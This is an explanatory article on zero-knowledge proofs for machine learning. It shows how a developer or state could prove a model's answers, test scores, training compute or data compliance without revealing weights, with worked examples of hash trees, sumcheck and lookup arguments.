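# Zero-knowledge proofs of machine learning training and inference

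## What is a zero-knowledge proof, and how could it apply to an AI model?

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Blockchains already use these proofs, and *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Lavin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also describes uses in voting, authentication and machine learning. An AI developer could use one to show that a particular model gave a particular answer, or reached a particular test score, while keeping secret the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

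Suppose two states that distrust each other have signed an agreement on advanced AI. State A tells State B that the model now answering questions in A's ministries is the same one that inspectors tested in the spring. A could settle the matter by giving B the weights, since B could then run the model itself and compare. But A will not do that, because B would then have the model, and B will not accept A's claim without evidence. Cryptographers call A the prover and B the verifier.

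### Convincing without showing

The standard everyday example is a cave, described by Quisquater, Guillou and Berson in *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*. Its entrance forks into two passages that each look like a dead end, but a hidden door joins the two ends and opens to secret words. A man called Mick Ali knows the words and wants to convince a television reporter of this without saying them in front of her. He goes in alone and takes one of the passages. The reporter then walks to the fork, tosses a coin, and calls out the side on which he must emerge. He can always obey because he knows the words, but an impostor could obey only if he happened to have chosen that side, a one in two chance. They do this forty times, so an impostor's chance of passing every round is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

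A zero-knowledge proof needs three properties, and the cave example has all of them. Completeness means that if the claim is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts, so Mick never fails. Soundness means that the verifier catches a prover with a false claim, except with a tiny probability called the soundness error, which is 2⁻⁴⁰ in the cave.

The second half of the story explains zero knowledge, which is harder to define. A rival reporter films an actor who looks like Mick but does not know the words. Half the scenes fail, so she cuts them and keeps filming until she has forty successes. In court, nobody can tell her tape from the genuine one. Her tape contains nothing about the secret, because nobody who made it knew the secret. The genuine tape looks the same, so it cannot contain anything about the secret either.

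The formal definition, from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), similarly requires that the verifier could have computed alone whatever it sees during the exchange, knowing only that the statement is true. This must hold even if the verifier breaks the rules. In one of the paper's examples, the prover claims that a number y is not a square modulo x, meaning that no whole number's square leaves remainder y when divided by x. The verifier sends a series of numbers, tossing a secret coin each time to choose between a random square and y times a random square, and the prover identifies which are squares. The prover can always do this if the claim is true, whereas if it is false, every number sent is a square and the prover can only guess. An honest verifier learns nothing new from the answers, because it tossed the coins itself. But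 a dishonest one could send 42 instead and find out whether 42 is a square modulo x, which nobody knew how to work out quickly from x and y alone. The paper goes on to give a version that prevents this. A hostile state would try something similar, so a proof that protects A only if B follows the rules would be of little use.

### Commitments and hash trees

Before A can prove anything about "the model", B needs a way to ensure that A's proofs all refer to the same model. Otherwise A could choose different weights to suit each claim. To prevent this, A can publish a commitment, a short value that fixes secret data so that A cannot change the data later without detection.

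The simplest commitments use a hash function, a public procedure H that turns data of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output. Suppose A splits its weights into four blocks, W1 to W4, and hashes each one to get h1 to h4. A then hashes these in pairs to get h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4), and hashes those two together to get the root, H(h12, h34). This is a hash tree, or Merkle tree, with four leaves. A gives B only the root.

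Months later, B asks to see block 3. A sends W3, h4 and h12. B computes h3 from W3, then h34 from h3 and h4, then the root from h12 and h34, and compares the result with the root it received at the start. If A has changed one digit of W3, every hash B computes will be different, including the root. The check needs one extra hash per level of the tree, so two for four leaves, twenty for about a million and thirty for about a billion.

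On its own, this is not enough for the two states, because opening a block reveals its contents to B, and if B opens only a few blocks at random, it will probably miss a single altered one. Proof systems prevent the leak by mixing in random numbers, so that what A opens carries no information about the weights. To catch small alterations, they run the data through an error-correcting code before building the tree. A change to one weight then changes a large share of the leaves, and a modest number of random openings will expose it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this family of proof systems and another that uses no tree and computes the short value as a weighted sum of millions of points on an elliptic curve.

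### Statement, witness and short proofs

Every proof separates what both sides can see from what only the prover knows. The public claim is the statement; the secret data that make it true are the witness. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, set out the case of a single model answer. The input x, the answer y and the commitment c are public, and the weights θ are the witness. The statement is that A knows weights θ such that

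$$h(\theta) = c \quad\text{and}\quad f_\theta(x) = y,$$

where h is the function that produced the commitment and f is the model's computation. Both halves are necessary. Without the first, A could pick any weights at all that happen to yield y.

The proof must also establish that A knows weights θ that match c. Countless different data sets share any given 32-byte hash, so B would learn nothing from a proof that such weights merely exist. Cryptographers therefore require a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who convinces the verifier must actually possess a valid witness.

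For a real computation, the witness also includes all the intermediate results. Lavin and colleagues use the formula a²b² + b²c² as an example. Suppose A claims to know three numbers that make the formula equal 40, and those secret numbers are 1, 2 and 3. The witness then contains the three numbers, their squares 1, 4 and 9, the products 4 and 36, and the total. Six equations connect these values: three squarings, two multiplications and one addition. If all six hold, the claim is true, and the proof convinces B that they hold without revealing any of the secret values.

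In the cave, the reporter had to be there to toss the coins. The Fiat–Shamir heuristic removes this requirement. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the coin toss. It cannot steer the outcome, because changing any message changes the hash unpredictably. The proof becomes a file that A sends once and anybody can check at any time. B can forward the file to a third state or an international inspectorate, which can check it for itself, whereas the reporter could not convince the judges of what she had seen.

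However, a dishonest prover can now try messages in private until the hash gives a favourable result. A computer can easily make a million million attempts, so forty coin tosses are no longer enough. Solberg (2026) reports a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³, roughly one in 10³¹, for *Sable*, a proof system for language models whose weights are already public. This figure assumes an idealised model of the hash function.

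A proof of this kind that is also short is called a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. It is called an "argument" because soundness holds only against provers with realistic amounts of computing power, and a prover with unlimited power could cheat. Zero knowledge is optional, and a SNARK that has it is called a zkSNARK. Solberg's proofs lack zero knowledge, which is one reason he intends them for public weights. State A's reason for using such a proof is zero knowledge.

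### The computation in question

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen2.5-32B, the main model in Solberg's tests). Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, where each output number is a sum of many products, and each product multiplies a weight or an earlier result by another number. Non-linear steps come between the matrix multiplications. One example is softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. Without these steps, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication. After the last layer, the model has a score for every possible next token, one token is added to the text, and the process repeats. Running a trained model this way is called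 inference.

A training step starts with the same forward pass on a batch of data. A backward pass then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and an update adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights, called experts. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400.7 billion weights, and Solberg reports that a token uses 16.15 billion of them, or about 4%. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design in which proving work grows with the number of weights a computation uses, and the prover never reads the idle experts. A model's answers can therefore take less work to prove than its total size suggests, although A still has to commit to all of the weights once.

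Floating-point arithmetic makes it harder to prove what a model computed. AI chips store numbers with a limited count of significant digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two fours first gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. A chip does billions of these operations, in an order that depends on its software and on how many requests it handles together. The differences are usually harmless, but as Solberg points out, one changed token changes every token after it. The same model may therefore give different outputs for the same input, while a proof needs a claim that is exactly true or false. Most systems avoid this problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic and proving the computation of that version.

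### Why proving costs more than computing

Proof systems work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers modulo a large prime p, where arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock. This keeps the arithmetic exact and lets the prover restate billions of small equations as a claim about a polynomial. A false claim fails at almost every point, so the verifier only needs to test it at a random one. Proofs for neural networks mostly use sumcheck for the long sums in matrix products and lookup arguments, which check non-linear steps against a table.

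AI chips are poorly suited to computing these proofs. They owe their speed to circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while field elements are 31 to 64 bits wide in the newer proof systems and about 256 bits in others. Xia and colleagues note that until very recently, GPU provers did not use the circuits that make GPUs good at AI. Small fields also create a risk of overflow. Solberg's prime is 2,130,706,433, and adding up 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers, which is common inside a transformer, can reach 2²⁹, about a quarter of that. Any value that passes the prime wraps around to a different number, and a cheating prover could use this to get a wrong result past the check. Each equation therefore needs a further guarantee that no value in it wrapped around.

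The prover must also commit to the witness, which includes every intermediate result of the computation. A model answering a question can discard most of these results once later steps have used them, but the prover has to encode and hash each one or feed it into an elliptic-curve sum. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts about 6 × 10¹¹ committed values, around nineteen for every weight in the model. These values don't fit in the memory of the GPU or the host computer, so his prover works through the model layer by layer and recomputes values it has no room to store. Training adds gradients to the witness. Xia and colleagues cite a proof of one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-weight model that allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total across the layers, though the step adjusted only a small add-on to the weights.

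Proving overhead, the usual summary figure, is the time spent on the proof divided by the time the plain computation takes. Solberg's overhead ranges from 41 to 50, measured against his own engine for the integer version, while Xia and colleagues put proofs of fine-tuning at about a thousand times the plain step. These ratios are hard to compare because each depends on how fast the plain baseline was, and Solberg's excludes the extra time needed for zero knowledge.

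### From theory to networks

Zero-knowledge proofs about AI models have been possible in principle for decades. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) introduced the idea. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson) then showed that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. NP covers any claim with a witness (supporting evidence) that a computer can check quickly, including the claim that a given set of weights produces a given answer.

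The first proofs for neural networks came in 2017, when *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) proved inference on networks of three and four layers, one of which read handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. It avoided the awkward non-linear steps by allowing only ones that a field can express directly, such as squaring. The proofs were not zero-knowledge and did not need to be, because the client checking the answer had supplied the model, the reverse of State B's position. Proofs that hide the weights followed within a few years. Peng and colleagues list a system from December 2020, vCNN, that took eight hours on a desktop processor to produce a proof for VGG16, an image classifier with 15 million weights. In November 2021, zkCNN took 88.3 seconds on a server for the same network, with a proof of 341 kilobytes.

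## Which claims about a model or a training run can be proved?

State A can prove any claim that a computer with access to A's secrets could check. Five such claims would matter to State B, and the table gives the statement and the witness for each.

| Claim | Public statement | Secret witness |
|---|---|---|
| This answer came from the committed weights | Commitment, question, answer | Weights, intermediate results, any hidden prompt or reasoning |
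| The committed model scored this much on this test | Commitment, test questions and correct answers, score | Weights, intermediate results and, if A wishes, the model's individual answers |
| The deployed model is the one that inspectors evaluated | Commitment in the test proof, commitment in the proof of a later answer | Weights |
| This run used at most so much computing | Commitment to the final weights, starting point, limit | Training data, number of steps, weights after every step |
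| The training data satisfy a stated rule | Commitments to the data and the final weights, the rule, the result | Every training example, weights after every step |

### An answer, a score and a deployed model

A claim about a single answer takes the least computing to prove. In a commercial service, though, the witness includes more than the weights. Providers usually place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question, and many models write hidden reasoning before the visible reply. In the *FlashProve-Next* design, the provider commits in advance to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for picking each token, and the hidden reasoning is part of the witness. The proof does not show that the reply is true or that any outside tools gave the model correct information.

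A developer can prove a model's test score by proving each of its answers, so that others can count the correct ones. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can prove scores for many kinds of model. Its toolkit, ezkl, converts a model into a list of equations. The developer runs the model on every test question and makes a proof for each answer. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so anyone can check that all the proofs carry the same hash and work out the score.

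The simplest way to publish the result is to put all the proofs in one file, but then everyone sees every answer. A competitor could train a copy of the model on the answers. An auditor could also learn things the developer didn't mean to disclose, for example that a face recognition system with a good overall score does much worse on some groups of people. To avoid both, the developer can publish only one further proof, which shows that the individual proofs are valid and add up to the stated score. State A would presumably do this, and B would then learn nothing about where the model is weak.

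These proofs took a lot of computation in 2024. Generating one took 0.3 seconds for a network of 3,600 weights, but 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) for nanoGPT, a small language model with 250,000 weights. The nanoGPT proof also required a 219-gigabyte key file. Checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. Each proof covers a single token, so at that speed a test of a thousand multiple-choice questions, with one token per answer, would take about 32 days to prove. Longer answers need more proofs, although the developer can generate the whole text first and then prove the tokens in parallel.

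Later systems handle far larger models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, timed the main operations of such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. The operations took 131 seconds for a sequence of 512 tokens, and checking took less than half a second. These timings cover the operations separately, so a complete proof of a score would take longer. *FlashProve-Next* describes FlashProve as the most efficient system for proving every layer of a model. FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the time an eight-GPU server takes to read in the same prompt.

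If the developer knows the test questions in advance, it can train the model to pass them, and South and colleagues list this among the limits of their own system. In the newer protocol from Liang and colleagues, the auditor first fixes the kind of test and the range of passing scores, the developer then commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the questions last. The developer still has to see the questions to make the proof, so the auditor needs new ones for every test and cannot use questions that must stay secret, such as detailed ones on weapons design.

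Once A has proved a score, the hash of the weights also helps show that the deployed model is the evaluated one. A vendor could tune a model for safety, report the results, and then serve the untuned version because it performs better, which South and colleagues compare to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In their "predict, then prove" scheme, the vendor returns answers immediately, and a user who doubts one can demand a proof that includes the hash from the evaluation. Because proofs take a lot of computation, users would challenge only some answers. If 1% of A's answers came from another model, and the evaluated model could not reproduce them, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

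A proof that A makes afterwards shows that the evaluated model can produce the answer, which is slightly weaker than showing that it did. The hash of the weights would also stay the same if A evaluated the model with one set of hidden instructions and deployed it with another, or gave it tools that it did not have during the test. B would need a commitment to these other parts as well, as in the *FlashProve-Next* design.

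### Computing and training data

The other two claims concern how A made the model, and they cannot be proved from the finished weights alone. The number of operations used in training, for instance, cannot be calculated from the weights. A would have to prove that a certain number of training steps from a certain starting point leads to the committed weights. The operation count can then be calculated from the size of the run. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 100 billion weights reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

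The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Unless the developer can show otherwise, it takes on extra duties. Developers count the operations themselves and notify the European Commission, so applying the threshold depends on their own reports.

A proof could replace such a report for a single run, but an upper limit applies to all the computing A did. If A proves that it reached its weights in a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, B still doesn't know whether A used another 10²⁵ on trial runs, or on an earlier model that wrote some of the training data. The run also has to begin from a public model or from random numbers that A did not choose, because B cannot see how much computing went into secret starting weights.

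The usual proposal for closing this gap is compute accounting. The owner of a set of AI chips declares what each chip did, provides evidence for each entry, and argues that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how an owner could do this by combining receipts for individual workloads. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a verifier could re-run some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs might supply some of the entries. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, groups from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed proofs of how much computing a training run used. Compute accounting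 does not cover chips that A never declared, and stopping a run when it hits the limit is a separate problem.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZkAudit, a two-part system for proving claims about training data. In the first part, the developer publishes a hash of every training example. Public random numbers then set the order in which the examples enter training, because a developer who chose the order could use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model. The developer proves each training step, including the backward pass and the update, and publishes the proofs with a commitment to the final weights. In the second part, an outsider proposes an audit function, which can be any calculation on the data and the weights. The developer runs it and publishes the result with a proof. For example, an artist could ask whether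 any training image closely resembles one of hers.

Training needs finer arithmetic than inference, because each update changes a weight by a tiny amount, and in whole numbers a tiny amount easily becomes zero. Earlier provers rounded every division down, whereas ZkAudit rounds to the nearest whole number. To prove that b is a divided by c, rounded in this way, the prover supplies a remainder r such that

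$$2a + c = 2cb + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c.$$

For 18 divided by 5, this gives 41 = 10 × 4 + 1, so b is 4, whereas rounding down would give 3. On three versions of MobileNet, a small image classifier, the change raised accuracy on the ImageNet test by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points.

Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds for the largest of these classifiers, depending on the precision of the numbers. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. A copyright audit on 1,020 flower photographs cost $108, or about 84 hours of server time at the $1.286 hourly rental price Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used. Auditing whether a movie recommender was suppressing a particular item cost between $0.42 and $10.59.

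However, they did not prove a whole training run. They trained the image models in fixed-point arithmetic, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and estimated that all the proofs for the cheapest acceptable run would cost $282. The runs were short and used small datasets. Later researchers have applied data rules to language models, though only for fine-tuning. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer commits to a dataset whose examples are tagged with their source and licence. The proof fails if the developer trains on an example that the rules exclude or exceeds a quota. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still describes proving which data, constraints and computing produced a model as a longer-term goal.

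A proof of training prevents A from committing to one dataset and training on another. It doesn't prevent A from putting a false licence tag on a stolen text, or from rewording a banned document until the similarity check no longer detects it. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the provider forges the dataset before committing to it, and describes this as normal for research on proofs of training. ZkAudit doesn't protect against poisoned data, meaning examples planted to change the model's behaviour. Assuming that the data is honest is reasonable when the provider has little reason to forge it, but a rival state may have a strong reason to do so.

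### Why "safe" has to become a test first

B probably cares more about whether A's model is safe than about any of these claims. A cannot prove a claim that general, because no program takes a set of weights and returns "safe" or "unsafe". A cannot prove a narrower claim either, such as "no question will make this model give usable instructions for a nerve agent". Someone would first have to define "usable instructions" precisely enough for a program to judge them. The claim also covers every possible question, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ questions of 100 tokens, too many to check one by one.

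A developer can prove a model's result on a test that stands in for safety. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, a safety check runs the model on examples of refusals or toxic text and computes a single number from its outputs, for instance how much probability the model gives to the correct responses. The model counts as safe if this number falls within limits that the auditor set in advance. If the test calls for written answers, the proof must also cover the marking. South and colleagues describe this problem for a programming test. To prove the score without releasing the programs the model wrote, the developer would have to prove both that the model wrote them and what happened when they ran. When another AI model does the marking, its mistakes affect the score.

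The proof has the same weaknesses as the test. A model might refuse every question in the test but comply when someone rewords one. The test can also miss rare failures. A model that gives a harmful answer to one question in 10,000 would answer 1,000 random questions without a failure about 90% of the time. Choosing the questions after A commits to the weights prevents A from training on those exact questions, but A can still train on similar ones.

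Scher and Thiergart warn that verifying many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible even after researchers solve the security problems, because the science of evaluations is at an early stage. Similarly, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if a state can verify that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, someone still has to work out whether that limit addresses the danger.

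### Who would ask for these proofs

Customers have a reason to want proofs of inference, because a provider can save money by quietly switching to a smaller model. Copyright holders might want proofs about training data, and regulators might want proof that a hospital is still using the version of a model they approved. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants paid a lot of attention to proving which version of a model is running, partly because this also helps developers detect tampering by their own staff. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* also suggests that governments and developers could want evidence of each other's restraint if they ever agreed to slow down AI development together.

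Not every claim about a model or a training run needs a full zero-knowledge proof. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits where the parties trust only cryptography and want evidence they can check again later. For a constant stream of answers, it recommends proving only a sample. Where the parties trust the hardware, it recommends trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that sign a report of the code they run. An audit between two rival states best fits the case for a full proof.

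No law or international agreement in force appears to require a cryptographic proof of any of the five claims, and the technology may not be ready for such a requirement. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems in use, finds that fifteen mechanisms already have a commercial basis at production scale and lists cryptographic verification as one of the main gaps.

The diplomatic demand is no stronger so far. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that, after a second summit in September, the US administration announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the first talks due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

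Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue now existed and the two sides were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo said each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

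An incident channel relies on each state's own reports, and in these accounts no official mentions checking the other side's models. The exchange on testing comes closest to something a proof could support, because if the two governments ever agreed on a common test, each could prove its model's score without handing over the weights.

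## How does a proof of a single model answer work?

Suppose State A's model has answered a question, and A wants to prove to State B that the answer came from the committed weights. Recent proof systems for language models differ in detail, but most follow roughly the same steps:

1. A commits to the weights. It does this once, and every later proof refers back to the same commitment.
2. A runs the integer version of the model on the question.
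3. A commits to the intermediate results that the later steps will need.
4. A proves the matrix products with sumcheck.
5. A proves the non-linear steps, such as softmax, with lookup arguments.
6. A links the layers, to show that each one started from the output of the one before.
7. A opens the commitments at random points, which ties all of these claims to the committed weights.

In practice A often does steps 4 to 6 together, one layer at a time.

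A model writes its answer one token at a time, but A can prove the whole answer in one pass. Each token depends only on the text before it, so A can run the question and the finished answer through the model together and prove that the model would have chosen each token of the answer. For a question of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200, the pass covers 1,199 positions, since the model never reads its own last token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that proving the token-by-token process itself would make the number of equations grow with the square of the length, or would require compute-intensive equations that imitate a computer's memory.

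The proof also has to cover how the model chose each token. If the model always takes the token with the highest score, A proves that this score is at least as high as every other one, which for Qwen2.5-32B means about 152,000 comparisons per token. Many services instead choose at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, and then A must not control the randomness. In Sable, the verifier supplies a random number that determines all of the model's random choices. Solberg also includes the stopping rule in the statement being proved. Otherwise A could cut off an inconvenient ending and still prove the shortened answer valid.

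### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication takes up most of a model's computing time, but checking a product is much less work than computing it. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a textbook on these methods, begins with a check that Freivalds published in 1977. Let M hold the numbers that enter a layer, W the weights, and P the product that the prover claims:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad W=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad P=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

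The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left, P times r is (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143). On the right, W times r is (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), and M times that is (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143). The two sides agree. If the prover had changed the 50 to 51, the left side would be (63, 145), and the verifier would see that the second entries differ.

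The verifier only multiplies matrices by vectors. For matrices of 5,000 rows and columns, this takes 75 million multiplications, compared with 125 billion for multiplying two such matrices in the usual way.

The prover must not know r in advance. If it knew that r would be (1, 2), it could replace 43 and 50 with 45 and 49, because 45 + 98 is also 143. Thaler's version draws one random number x modulo a prime p and uses the vector r = (1, x, x², …). An error in a row of P then becomes a polynomial in x, and the verifier misses it only if x is a root. For n × n matrices, this polynomial has at most n − 1 roots, so a wrong product passes with a probability of at most (n − 1)/p. With n = 5,000 and a prime of about 2.1 billion, like Solberg's, that bound is about one in 426,000. A second check with a new random number would bring it down to less than one in 10¹¹.

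However, State B cannot run Freivalds' check, because the check requires W, which is secret. The check also requires M and P for every layer, which would be a lot of data to send and would reveal a great deal about the weights.

### Sumcheck

Sumcheck gets around this by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about single values. Take the 22 in the top right corner of P. It is a sum of two products, 1 × 6 + 2 × 8, from the top row of M and the right-hand column of W. The prover draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line 1 + x equals 1 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, and the line 6 + 2x equals 6 and 8 at the same points. Multiplying the lines gives

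$$g(x) = (1+x)(6+2x) = 6 + 8x + 2x^2.$$

The two products in the sum are g(0) = 6 and g(1) = 16, so the claim is that g(0) + g(1) = 22.

The prover sends the coefficients 6, 8 and 2, and the verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 22. The verifier then picks a random point, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives 6 + 24 + 18 = 48 there. The two lines give 4 and 12, whose product is also 48, so the verifier accepts.

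Suppose the prover claims 23 instead. It can't send the true polynomial, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22, so it sends 6 + 9x + 2x², whose values add up to 6 + 17 = 23. At the point 3 this polynomial gives 51, but the lines still give 48, so the verifier rejects. The false polynomial differs from the true one by x, so the verifier would have accepted it only if it had picked 0.

A cleverer prover could choose a false polynomial that matches the true one at two points, but no more, because two different quadratic polynomials cannot agree at more than two points. The prover's chance of escaping detection is therefore at most two divided by the number of points the verifier can choose from. Ten points would be too few, since the prover could escape one time in five. Sable draws the random numbers for these rounds from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so the total chance of an escape over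 a million quadratic rounds is below one in 2¹⁰⁰.

Longer sums need more rounds. Suppose each list has four entries. In the first round, the prover sends a polynomial that covers the whole sum, and the verifier checks it and picks a random number r. Each pair of neighbouring entries a and b is then replaced by their blend at r, (1 − r)a + rb, which is the value at r of the line that equals a at 0 and b at 1. This leaves two entries in each list for the next round. A row of Qwen2.5-32B's main matrices has 5,120 entries, so a sumcheck takes 13 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each. At the end, the verifier needs one fully blended number from each list.

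### From one entry to the whole network

Proving every entry separately would be far too much work, since a layer that turns 4,096 tokens into rows of 5,120 numbers has about 21 million of them. The verifier can blend the entries instead, so that one sum stands for the whole matrix. In the small example it picks a random number for the rows, say 2, and another for the columns, say 3. (Larger matrices need a separate number for each halving.)

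Blending the rows of P at 2 gives (67, 78), and blending those two numbers at 3 gives 100. If P is correct, the prover must reach the same number from M and W. Blending the rows of M at 2 gives (5, 6), blending the columns of W at 3 gives (8, 10), and 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. If the prover had changed the 50 in P to 51, blending P would have given 106 instead of 100.

The prover now runs one sumcheck on 5 × 8 + 6 × 10. If the verifier picks 4 as the random point, two claims remain, that M blends to 9 at the numbers 2 and 4 and that W blends to 16 at 4 and 3.

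The verifier checks the claim about W against the weight commitment. M is the output of an earlier step in the network, so the prover can prove the claim about M in the same way, which produces a claim about the step before that. The prover and verifier continue back through the layers until they reach the tokens of the question, which the verifier knows. Working backwards like this is the idea behind the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. The verifier sees only one blended number from each of the matrices in between.

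In an earlier version of GKR, the prover's work grew as S log S, where S is the number of additions and multiplications in the computation. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* reduced this to a fixed multiple of S when the connections between the operations follow a regular pattern. The method above for matrix products takes even less work. According to Thaler, the prover may compute the product in any way, and the extra work for the proof grows only with the number of entries in the matrices. In practice, the prover is a fraction of a percent slower than a program that only multiplies the matrices. The advantage is smaller on AI chips, which multiply 8-bit numbers much faster than field elements.

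Liang and colleagues use a single sumcheck design for all the weight matrices in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and for the products inside attention. Additions take even less work. A transformer repeatedly adds the input of a step back to its output. Blending a sum gives the same result as adding the blends, so the verifier can split a claim about the sum into one about the input and one about the output, without a sumcheck.

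The prover must commit to its intermediate results before it receives any of the random numbers, but because the proof runs backwards through the model, it needs those results again in reverse order. Solberg's prover therefore goes through the model twice. On the way forward it commits to each layer's results and saves only the layer's input. On the way back it recomputes each layer from that saved input and proves it.

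*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and connects the proofs with a chain of hashes, so that the output of one layer has to match the input of the next. The prover can then work on all the layers at the same time on different machines, and the proofs for a 12-layer model add up to about 83 kilobytes. Wang also offers a way to rank the layers for auditors who can't check all of them, but an auditor who skips a layer loses the full guarantee, because the prover could cheat in that layer and prove the others honestly.

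### Lookup arguments for the non-linear steps

Sumcheck works on sums of products, and steps such as softmax do not have that form. A common solution is to list the function's values in a public table and prove that every pair of input and output appears in it. For example, the table for ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has five rows for integer inputs from −2 to 2: (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2).

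Suppose a layer applied ReLU to the inputs 1, 2 and 1, and got 1, 2 and 1. The prover commits to these pairs and to how often it used each row of the table, which is twice for (1, 1) and once for (2, 2). The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and turns each pair into the single number input + 10 × output. The layer's three pairs become 11, 22 and 11. The verifier picks another random number, say 12, and the prover has to show that two sums of fractions are equal:

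$$\frac{1}{12-11}+\frac{1}{12-22}+\frac{1}{12-11} \;=\; \frac{2}{12-11}+\frac{1}{12-22} \;=\; 1.9.$$

The left-hand sum runs over the layer's pairs, and the right-hand sum runs over the table, with the counts as numerators. If the prover had claimed that the last 1 became a 2, its pair would turn into 21, and the left-hand sum would fall to about 0.79. The prover could make the right-hand sum match by changing the counts, but it committed to them before it learned the number 12. This method is called LogUp, and Sable uses GKR to prove the sums.

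Because field arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, LogUp can miss an error if there are too many lookups. If the prover used the same wrong pair exactly p times, the pair would add p equal terms to the sum. These total zero modulo p, so the check would not detect the error. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg counts about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, more than 300 times his prime. His prover therefore splits them into groups of at most 2³⁰, each with its own counts.

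Many of these lookups check rounding rather than activation functions. After a matrix product, the model has to divide and round large totals to scale them back down to small numbers. Dividing 1,000 by 16 gives 62 with a remainder of 8, and the prover can show this with the equation 1,000 = 16 × 62 + 8. But 1,000 = 16 × 60 + 40 is also true, so the equation alone would let a dishonest prover claim 60. Looking up the remainder in a table of the numbers 0 to 15 rules out 40. For a typical rounded number in Sable, the prover needs one committed value and two lookups.

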